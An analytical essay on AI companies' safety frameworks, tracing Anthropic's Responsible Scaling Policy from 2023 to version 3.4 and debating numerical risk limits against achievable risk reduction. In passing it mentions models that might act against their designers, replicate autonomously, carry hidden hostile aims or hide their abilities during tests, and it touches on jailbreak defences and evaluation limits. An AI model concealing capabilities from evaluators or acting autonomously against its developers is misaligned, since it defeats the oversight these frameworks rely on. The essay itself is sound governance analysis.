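# Should AI companies' safety frameworks aim for low risk or for achievable risk reduction?

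## What do safety frameworks promise, and where did the dispute begin?

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The usual fears are that models will help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or that they will act on their own against their designers' intentions.

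Sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to write safety policies. A year and a half later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development.

People who take these dangers seriously disagree about what a framework should aim for. Some want a company to keep the risk from its own models below a stated limit, and to stop training or releasing models if it can't. Others want it to reduce risk as much as it can while still competing, because a company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful rivals. The documents that started the practice in 2023 contain support for both views.

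### One if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. The company promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, works through one example in detail. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, disclosed in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

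Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still have both the expertise and the desire. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the need for expertise for anyone with access to it. Karnofsky's example of a "tripwire", his term for a capability threshold, is the point where a model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, for a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field.

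It is hard to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give such people the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group working without it. Researchers can come closer by having volunteers do comparable laboratory work with harmless substitutes, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also put a human expert in the model's place, watch where novices need the most help, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. Most tests in 2024 were simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding a real project, so a poor score is evidence that the model is well short of the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has reached it. A model may also do better with another prompt or an extra tool than it did in the test. Karnofsky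 therefore allows for a buffer, so that the safeguards are due when tests suggest that the model is near the threshold.

The safeguards cover both release and storage. The company may release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. To meet the release condition, a company can train the model to refuse, monitor requests or try to remove the dangerous knowledge, but these defences pass only if a red team attacks them and fails to break them. A company that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

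None of this sets an acceptable level of risk. The 10 percent is one attacker's chance of success with the model's full help. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try and how many of them get past the safeguards. With invented numbers, if 20 people try each year, one in 100 gets past the safeguards and one in ten of those succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. Karnofsky's commitment gives a figure for an attacker's chance of success, but only the word "reliably" for the safeguards. A risk tolerance, as advocates of a stated limit use the term, would cap the expected number of successful attacks.

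### Absolute and marginal risk

The two aims lead to different decisions when a company's safeguards aren't ready and its rivals are moving ahead. A company that has accepted a limit on absolute risk pauses. Absolute risk is the chance that the company's own models will cause a catastrophe with safeguards in place, regardless of what other developers do. A company that aims for the largest achievable reduction continues, using the strongest safeguards it can adopt while still competing. It has reason to look instead at marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models.

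Suppose that a poorly guarded model would create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year if it were the only one of its kind on the market. One company already sells such a model, and a competitor now releases an equally capable and equally poorly guarded one. Most attackers needed only one such model, so the total risk rises from 1 percent to perhaps 1.1 percent. The competitor's absolute risk is 1 percent and its marginal risk is 0.1 percent. A limit of 0.5 percent would therefore forbid the release if it applied to absolute risk, but permit it if it applied to marginal risk. The first company could then use the competitor's model to justify its own next release in the same way.

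Anthropic recognized this problem in its first RSP, published in 2023. It measured danger against what people could already learn from sources such as search engines and textbooks. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from rivals' models would therefore not make the same risk from Anthropic's models acceptable.

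### The proposals of September 2023

Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published an explanation of the general idea, on which it had been advising Anthropic. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an RSP specifies what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue. A good RSP would name the dangerous capabilities, the protections they require and the tests that give early warning. It would also commit the developer to pause if the protections fell behind, and let outsiders check that the developer was keeping its commitments. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause.

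METR first presented responsible scaling policies as a compromise. The original text, which survives in a copy posted as *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, called them "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups only had to agree on what a company should do if tests found danger, even if they disagreed about how likely that was. One early commenter on that copy wrote that both a total stop and an accelerationist attitude could in principle fit the framework, depending on the details.

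A month later METR revised the page. It dropped the phrase about a middle ground and added that voluntary commitments would probably not contain the risks and were no substitute for regulation. It also changed its statement that adopting an RSP "should be" a reliable signal of a developer's caution to "should ideally be". METR explained in a note that some readers had worried it would seem to regard RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably.

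Both versions of the idea had to deal with rivals who ignore it. METR accepted that RSPs could increase risk if careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. It therefore included an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling up its models if it believed the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

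Under METR's clause, a company may exceed the limit but may not redefine it to appear compliant. Karnofsky's one-line version in the Carnegie paper is looser. It lets a company stop adhering to its commitments if an actor not bound by them is close to building more capable models. He referred readers to METR's fuller wording, and he hoped the situation was not imminent, since the developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had shown interest in if-then commitments.

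METR's clause would have allowed a looser policy than the one Anthropic wrote. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its then-current models at ASL-2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could scale up models faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for the level they had reached.

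Anthropic set out a fairly detailed procedure for this pause commitment. It would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin. If a test triggered before the required security was in place, Anthropic would stop training while staff examined whether the test had been too cautious. If the test had not been too cautious, training could resume only after the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its leadership would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

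The exception was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would itself help with the defence. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards does not seem comparable.

The first RSP was structured as an absolute limit on risk, with a pause attached, but it gave outsiders no figure to check that limit against. Anthropic promised not to release an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe, and it had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarised the 2023 promise as one to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic decided what was acceptable, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term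 Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

### What the early supporters expected

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, did not believe they would make AI development safe. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. A lot of risk would remain, and he thought it reasonable to complain that private companies running a 1 percent risk of human extinction are not "responsible". He thought the public should demand more safety than developers would offer voluntarily, and that only regulation could secure it.

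In the comments, one reader objected to the tenfold figure. The reader thought that outcomes depend mostly on how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend, and that a pause of a few years would make little difference. The reader estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 percent to about 50. Christiano replied that a very good RSP would force a much longer pause if the problem proved that hard, and that the tenfold estimate assumed international coordination to regulate AI. The figure therefore does not show what one company could achieve with a voluntary policy.

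Christiano thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs, though it would have major downsides and was politically unlikely. He was more doubtful about a pause in the West alone while chip production continued, because it could push development into laxer jurisdictions and lead to faster catch-up growth later.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), made a bolder case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their RSPs. He also thought companies would find it easier to promise to stop at some future level of danger than to give up something they already had. Under his plan, governments would then make the policies mandatory.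 Once models became capable enough that they might seize control, developers could keep scaling only if they showed that they understood a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims.

The plan depends heavily on governments acting. One commenter on the post pointed out that a company pausing on its own until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives the race, which pushes it not to pause or to resume early. In early 2025, a reviewer revisited the essay in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *RSPs are pauses done right* and thought its slogan was wrong for voluntary policies but roughly right for policies that international regulation enforces. By then the reviewer saw no likely path to either broad adoption or durable regulation.

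Karnofsky supported RSPs for different reasons. In 2023 he would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause, backed by regulation and including chip production. He was far less sure about partial pauses, which might move the work to other countries or leave it to people who worried less. He valued RSPs because they might lead to wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause at all. But the Carnegie paper says plainly that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run.

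The founders' intentions came into dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic issued RSP 3.0. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned many of its earlier commitments. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change and listed a substantial voluntary pause, without regulation behind it, as "not a core goal" of the original effort. Commenters on Karnofsky's piece checked this against the Carnegie paper. One thought it would be odd to read its promise to delay development "if needed" as holding only when others delayed too. Another pointed to the paper's escape clauses and its emphasis on government action.

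The record supports Karnofsky's account of the theory behind RSPs better than his account of Anthropic's own promise. METR and Karnofsky both allowed for an escape clause, and both ultimately looked to regulation to contain the risk. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, Anthropic described its RSP as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A reader in 2023 had good reason to take that as a promise to stop even if competitors did not.

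## Why aim for achievable risk reduction while rivals race?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful firms set the pace, and the firm that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

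Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, published a much longer argument the same day, speaking only for himself. He wanted safety policies to achieve as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of business "pain". He thought that very burdensome safeguards that achieved little would turn people against safety work in general.

### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

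He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. They would find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look deluded. He therefore doubts that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every side would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the others. He also thinks a company has more influence when it asks for regulation from a strong position, just as an offer of a draw carries more weight from the player who is winning. A lone pause might still be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts anyone can specify them in advance.

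METR's escape clause assumed that a company in danger could convince the authorities of it. Karnofsky now thinks there is a long "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that risk is low and the point where it can convince others that risk is high. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A strict limit would require a pause at the start of the grey zone, when the company has little evidence to show the public, and Karnofsky expects people would dismiss the pause as a false alarm. Someone who favours a limit can accept all of this and still see a reason to pause, since a company that cannot show its risk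 is low has no way to show it is within the limit.

Karnofsky's third complaint is that Anthropic had set itself goals it couldn't reach. Staff generally understood the next safety level, ASL-4, to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, the think tank whose scale of security levels Anthropic uses, had described the top level as currently impossible to achieve. Staff prepared for ASL-4 with less urgency than they had for ASL-3. They could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

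Those goals also put pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they found that a model had crossed one of the thresholds, the policy would require a costly slowdown with, in Karnofsky's view, little public benefit. He described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. The company's own notes show that its assessments left much room for such pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

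Karnofsky wants goals that are ambitious but achievable, and his best example is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to give forbidden help. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Deploying them also required work from engineers, customer-service staff and the partner companies that sell access to Claude, most of whom had other priorities. Because the RSP had made jailbreak resistance a declared company goal, the staff responsible for the policy could press all of these groups to work on it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would otherwise have had weaker protection, though he is unsure it was worth the effort.

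Karnofsky calls the RSP's record on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. But staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled insiders, and he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from routine security.

This evidence all comes from one insider, who led the change and has a financial interest that he disclosed in 2024. Anthropic also set the jailbreak target under the old policy, by asking what would make the risk low, and missing it could have meant holding back a model. The example therefore can't show that a target without such a penalty works as well. Karnofsky replies that most of the pressure came from having a public goal that leadership supported, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews would still be a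 strong incentive. He considers the question open.

The new system has produced a little evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company graded its own result, and it had started with a technical method it expected to work. The goal is therefore a good example of an achievable one, but weaker evidence that such goals push a company to do what it would otherwise neglect.

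### From RSP 2.0 to RSP 3.4

The policy had been loosening for some time before the rewrite. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic replaced predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It dropped the sixfold safety margin and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. It also widened the 2023 exception for extreme emergencies. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, their analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that the new exception applied if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

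Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 added a threshold for AI help to state weapons programmes, and version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment" and kept the exception for rivals in a footnote.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably require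 RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards it could lower if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the lost promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated public goals. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover the models Anthropic sells and some that it uses only internally.

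Anthropic's policy sets extra requirements for cases where the company judges the risk from the industry's models to be high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve it. The policy allows the comparison with rivals that Anthropic ruled out in 2023, but requires the company to admit when its own models pose a significant absolute risk.

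Some promises to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress by automating AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
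| Strong evidence shows that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these promises requires a delay when at least one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. They also don't require a delay when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and the company expects that it often won't have enough information to tell.

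Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and would strongly consider doing so. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, committed the company to disclosing each redaction in the public reports, but guaranteed a fully unredacted copy to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

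Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which determines when a model counts as highly capable. Under the latest wording, a steady pace of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on its current models. If a highly capable model is now imminent, the first two promises in the table depend mainly on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

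### How much worse would the rival have to become?

Nobody has measured how a pause at one company changes the risk from the others, but invented figures can show when the collective-action argument holds. Suppose a careful lab's models pose a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and a careless lab's pose 3 percent. If the two risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97), or about 4 percent. If the careful lab pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3 percent. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the careless lab's risk by more than about one percentage point, which could happen if that lab gains customers and staff and moves faster.

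If the careful lab's own risk is instead 10 percent, the total starts at 12.7 percent, and a pause lowers it unless the rival's risk rises from 3 percent to at least 12.7 percent. In general, if the careful lab's risk is *c* and the rival's is *r*, the rival's risk has to rise by *c* × (1 − *r*) to cancel the benefit of the pause. The argument against pausing therefore weakens as a company's own models become more dangerous, which is when the old commitment would have taken effect.

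The break-even point is lower if the two labs' risks overlap. If attackers could use either lab's model, the careful lab's withdrawal removes only the risk its model adds to the rival's, so a small rise in the rival's risk is enough to cancel the gain. This applies better to misuse than to the danger that a lab loses control of its own system. The careful lab may also be making its rival safer. If its research and example keep the rival's risk at 3 percent instead of 5, a pause that ended this influence would raise the total from about 4 percent to 5. But a temporary pause could have lasting benefits if the lab used it to build better safeguards.

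Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not think the catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high. On that view, a lone pause at the time would have achieved little. His argument gives less support for dropping the commitment for later years, when the risk might be ten times higher. For those years, he relies on the claims that nobody can write a good rule in advance and that Anthropic can still pause without one.

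### Broken promises and the "race to the top"

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he said that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Williams and Freund agree that the escape clause made the commitments conditional in principle, but they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that it was bound.

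A company that drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep also gives people less reason to believe its next one. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. That asks a lot of outsiders, who valued the commitment because they did not want to rely on the company's later judgment. He argues more convincingly against the suggestion that Anthropic should have kept the policy until it needed the escape clause. In his view, staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, and other companies would have learned from a last-minute exit that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

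Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion. They first reacted rather negatively to RSP 3.0, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it wouldn't follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, though they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

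They also worry that other firms, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which leads companies to loosen their commitments further. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so he sees little loss in admitting it. He hopes that outsiders will compare the companies' actual Risk Reports and pressure those with poor ones.

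The criticism grew louder in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The pledge did become weaker, but "quietly" is a poor description of RSP 3.0, which Anthropic published with a public explanation. The statement does not settle what a framework should aim for, and its signatories are unlikely to agree on a limit. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, a leading accelerationist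 known as Beff Jezos.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's general strategy later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "race to the top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes the others to copy it. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

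The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits this account. But publishing a framework takes little effort, and Amodei's recruitment example does not show that rivals would copy a safeguard that would delay them by months. The same process could also spread a weaker policy, as Williams and Freund fear.

Williams and Freund had argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei's essay partly does this by outlining legislation that includes mandatory audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he now wants the field to slow down, and he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced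 AI models to improve safety*).

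## Why demand a stated limit on risk?

Anthropic now wants outsiders to judge it by its Risk Reports, but its policy gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, criticized the same omission a month after the first RSP came out, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argues that managing a risk means showing that it is below an acceptable level, so a company has to state that level first, as a likelihood and a severity. In his view, a company that doesn't know whether it meets the level has failed.

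One of Campos's examples was Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. He replied that this might mean one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below one in a thousand. If such a model did survive on its own, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

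Capability thresholds have the same weakness. METR had suggested setting one for biological weapons at the point where most people with a life-sciences degree could do as well with a model's help as PhD specialists do without it. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of those graduates could do so. Nobody can answer that without first setting a limit on the chance of an attack.

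SaferAI's later work adds two reasons to state the limit. First, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance even if the company never states one. Outsiders can't see an unstated tolerance, so they can't dispute it. Second, a stated tolerance makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards. Anyone who compares RSP 2.2 with RSP 3.0 can see that Anthropic promises less, but can't see how much more risk it is prepared to accept.

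SaferAI wants the parts of a framework to follow from one another. The company states how much risk it will tolerate and works out how a given ability could lead to harm. From these it derives a test result that signals danger and a measurable standard its safeguards must meet once a model gets that result. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses. This is still an if-then commitment, but the company can explain why it chose that threshold and that safeguard.

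Campos also attacked METR's escape clause for companies with more dangerous rivals, calling it the "white knight clause". He could not think of a company that saw itself as the bad guy. He thought OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would all say they had to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power.

His remedy was milder than his criticism. He wanted companies to rename their policies "voluntary safety commitments" and admit they couldn't show that these commitments were enough. He also wanted them to publish separately the measures that would be enough, so that governments could impose them, and he encouraged companies to promise to adopt those measures if all the other large developers did. RSP 3.0, with its short list of promises and longer list of recommendations for the industry, looks a lot like this, but it still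 doesn't state the probability.

One commenter agreed with Campos that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought he had missed the real disagreement. The commenter believed that writing weak policies into law would make it easier to pass stronger ones, and that there would be many chances to do so. Campos expected there to be much less time, and feared that policymakers would mistake the weak policies for adequate ones.

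### What a limit would require

Suppose a company accepts at most a 0.1 percent chance each year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack. Suppose also that ten groups try each year, and that without safeguards the model raises each group's chance of success by one percentage point. The chance of at least one extra successful attack is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. To meet the company's limit, the safeguards have to remove about 99 percent of the added risk.

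More generally, suppose *n* groups try, the model adds *u* to each group's chance of success, and the tolerance is *T*. The safeguards must then remove a share of at least 1 − *T*/(*n* × *u*) of the added risk. In the table, the tolerance stays at 0.1 percent and the other two figures vary.

| Groups that try each year | Added chance of success for each | Expected extra attacks a year without safeguards | Share of the added risk that safeguards must remove |
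|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.001 | None |
| 10 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 percentage point | 0.1 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 5 | 99.98% |

The same limit requires no safeguards in the first row and almost perfect ones in the last, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

The company would also have to know how well its safeguards work. If they remove 95 percent of the added risk instead of 99, about 0.5 percent remains, which is five times the limit. Suppose safeguards work by stopping some groups completely, and testers can recruit groups as capable as real attackers. The testers would have to see about 60 groups in a row fail to be 95 percent confident that the safeguards stop at least 95 percent of such groups. To be equally confident that the safeguards stop at least 99 percent, they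 would need about 300.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried this kind of calculation on real risks. They multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI. They then adjusted for how the company releases the model, because users can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights they can download. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had to supply their own illustrative figures for attack volumes, success rates and the effects of release. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

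Publishing such a calculation would still expose a company's assumptions. A critic could accept the ten groups and dispute the one percentage point, which is impossible when the policy only promises that attackers will "reliably" fail. But a company that chooses its own inputs can meet almost any limit. Campos wanted an independent body to pick a panel of forecasters and risk experts, who would estimate, for example, the yearly chance that Russia or China steals an ASL-3 model. Without such a panel, a numerical tolerance could leave the company with as much discretion as before and make its decisions look more rigorous than they are.

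### Nuclear power and aviation

SaferAI takes its model from industries that already use numerical targets. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set its safety goals in 1986. Under its two numerical objectives, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average risk of accidental death for people near a plant, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the local risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents killed five people in 10,000 each year, reactor accidents should kill at most five in 10 million. Campos also cites a requirement that reactor designs keep serious core damage to less than once in 10,000 years.

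In aviation, the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from an overall aim of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Nobody can fly a test aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers have to calculate the probability. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the American regulator, the FAA, covers how to do this and how to justify the assumptions and data.

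AI companies can't divide up an allowance in this way because they have no comparable list of failures. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they studied at 10 percent or less for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. AI failures also differ from mechanical ones such as a cracked turbine blade, because an attacker can search for weak points and a model might hide its abilities during a test. Stelling and colleagues accept these differences, and add that some AI disasters might be irreversible, which would rule out learning from accidents as aviation did. They conclude that AI companies need to do more in advance than older industries did.

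Competition is a bigger problem for the comparison. A nuclear or aviation regulator imposes its standards on every operator in its jurisdiction, so a careful airline doesn't lose passengers to one that ignores the standards. An AI company that adopts a limit alone has no such protection from its competitors. The nuclear example is therefore a good argument for a legal limit, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's objection to a voluntary one.

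The history of nuclear power weakens another objection, that nobody should set numbers until the evidence is good. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares AI today with nuclear safety before 1975, when the NRC published the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety. Reactors had failed too rarely for anyone to calculate a failure rate, and according to an account Campos cites, the industry and the public were free to believe whatever they liked about the rate. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* offers nine probabilistic models of AI-assisted cyberattacks as a first attempt at the same change for AI.

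Even the NRC did not turn its 1986 objectives directly into law. It describes the policy as "not a regulation", though the objectives influenced its later rules, including those for deciding whether existing plants need upgrades.

### Using a limit that nobody can measure well

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues at GovAI (2024) recommend something similar for AI companies. They consider limits on risk better founded than capability thresholds but much harder to apply, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They would have a company state how much risk it accepts, use that limit to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

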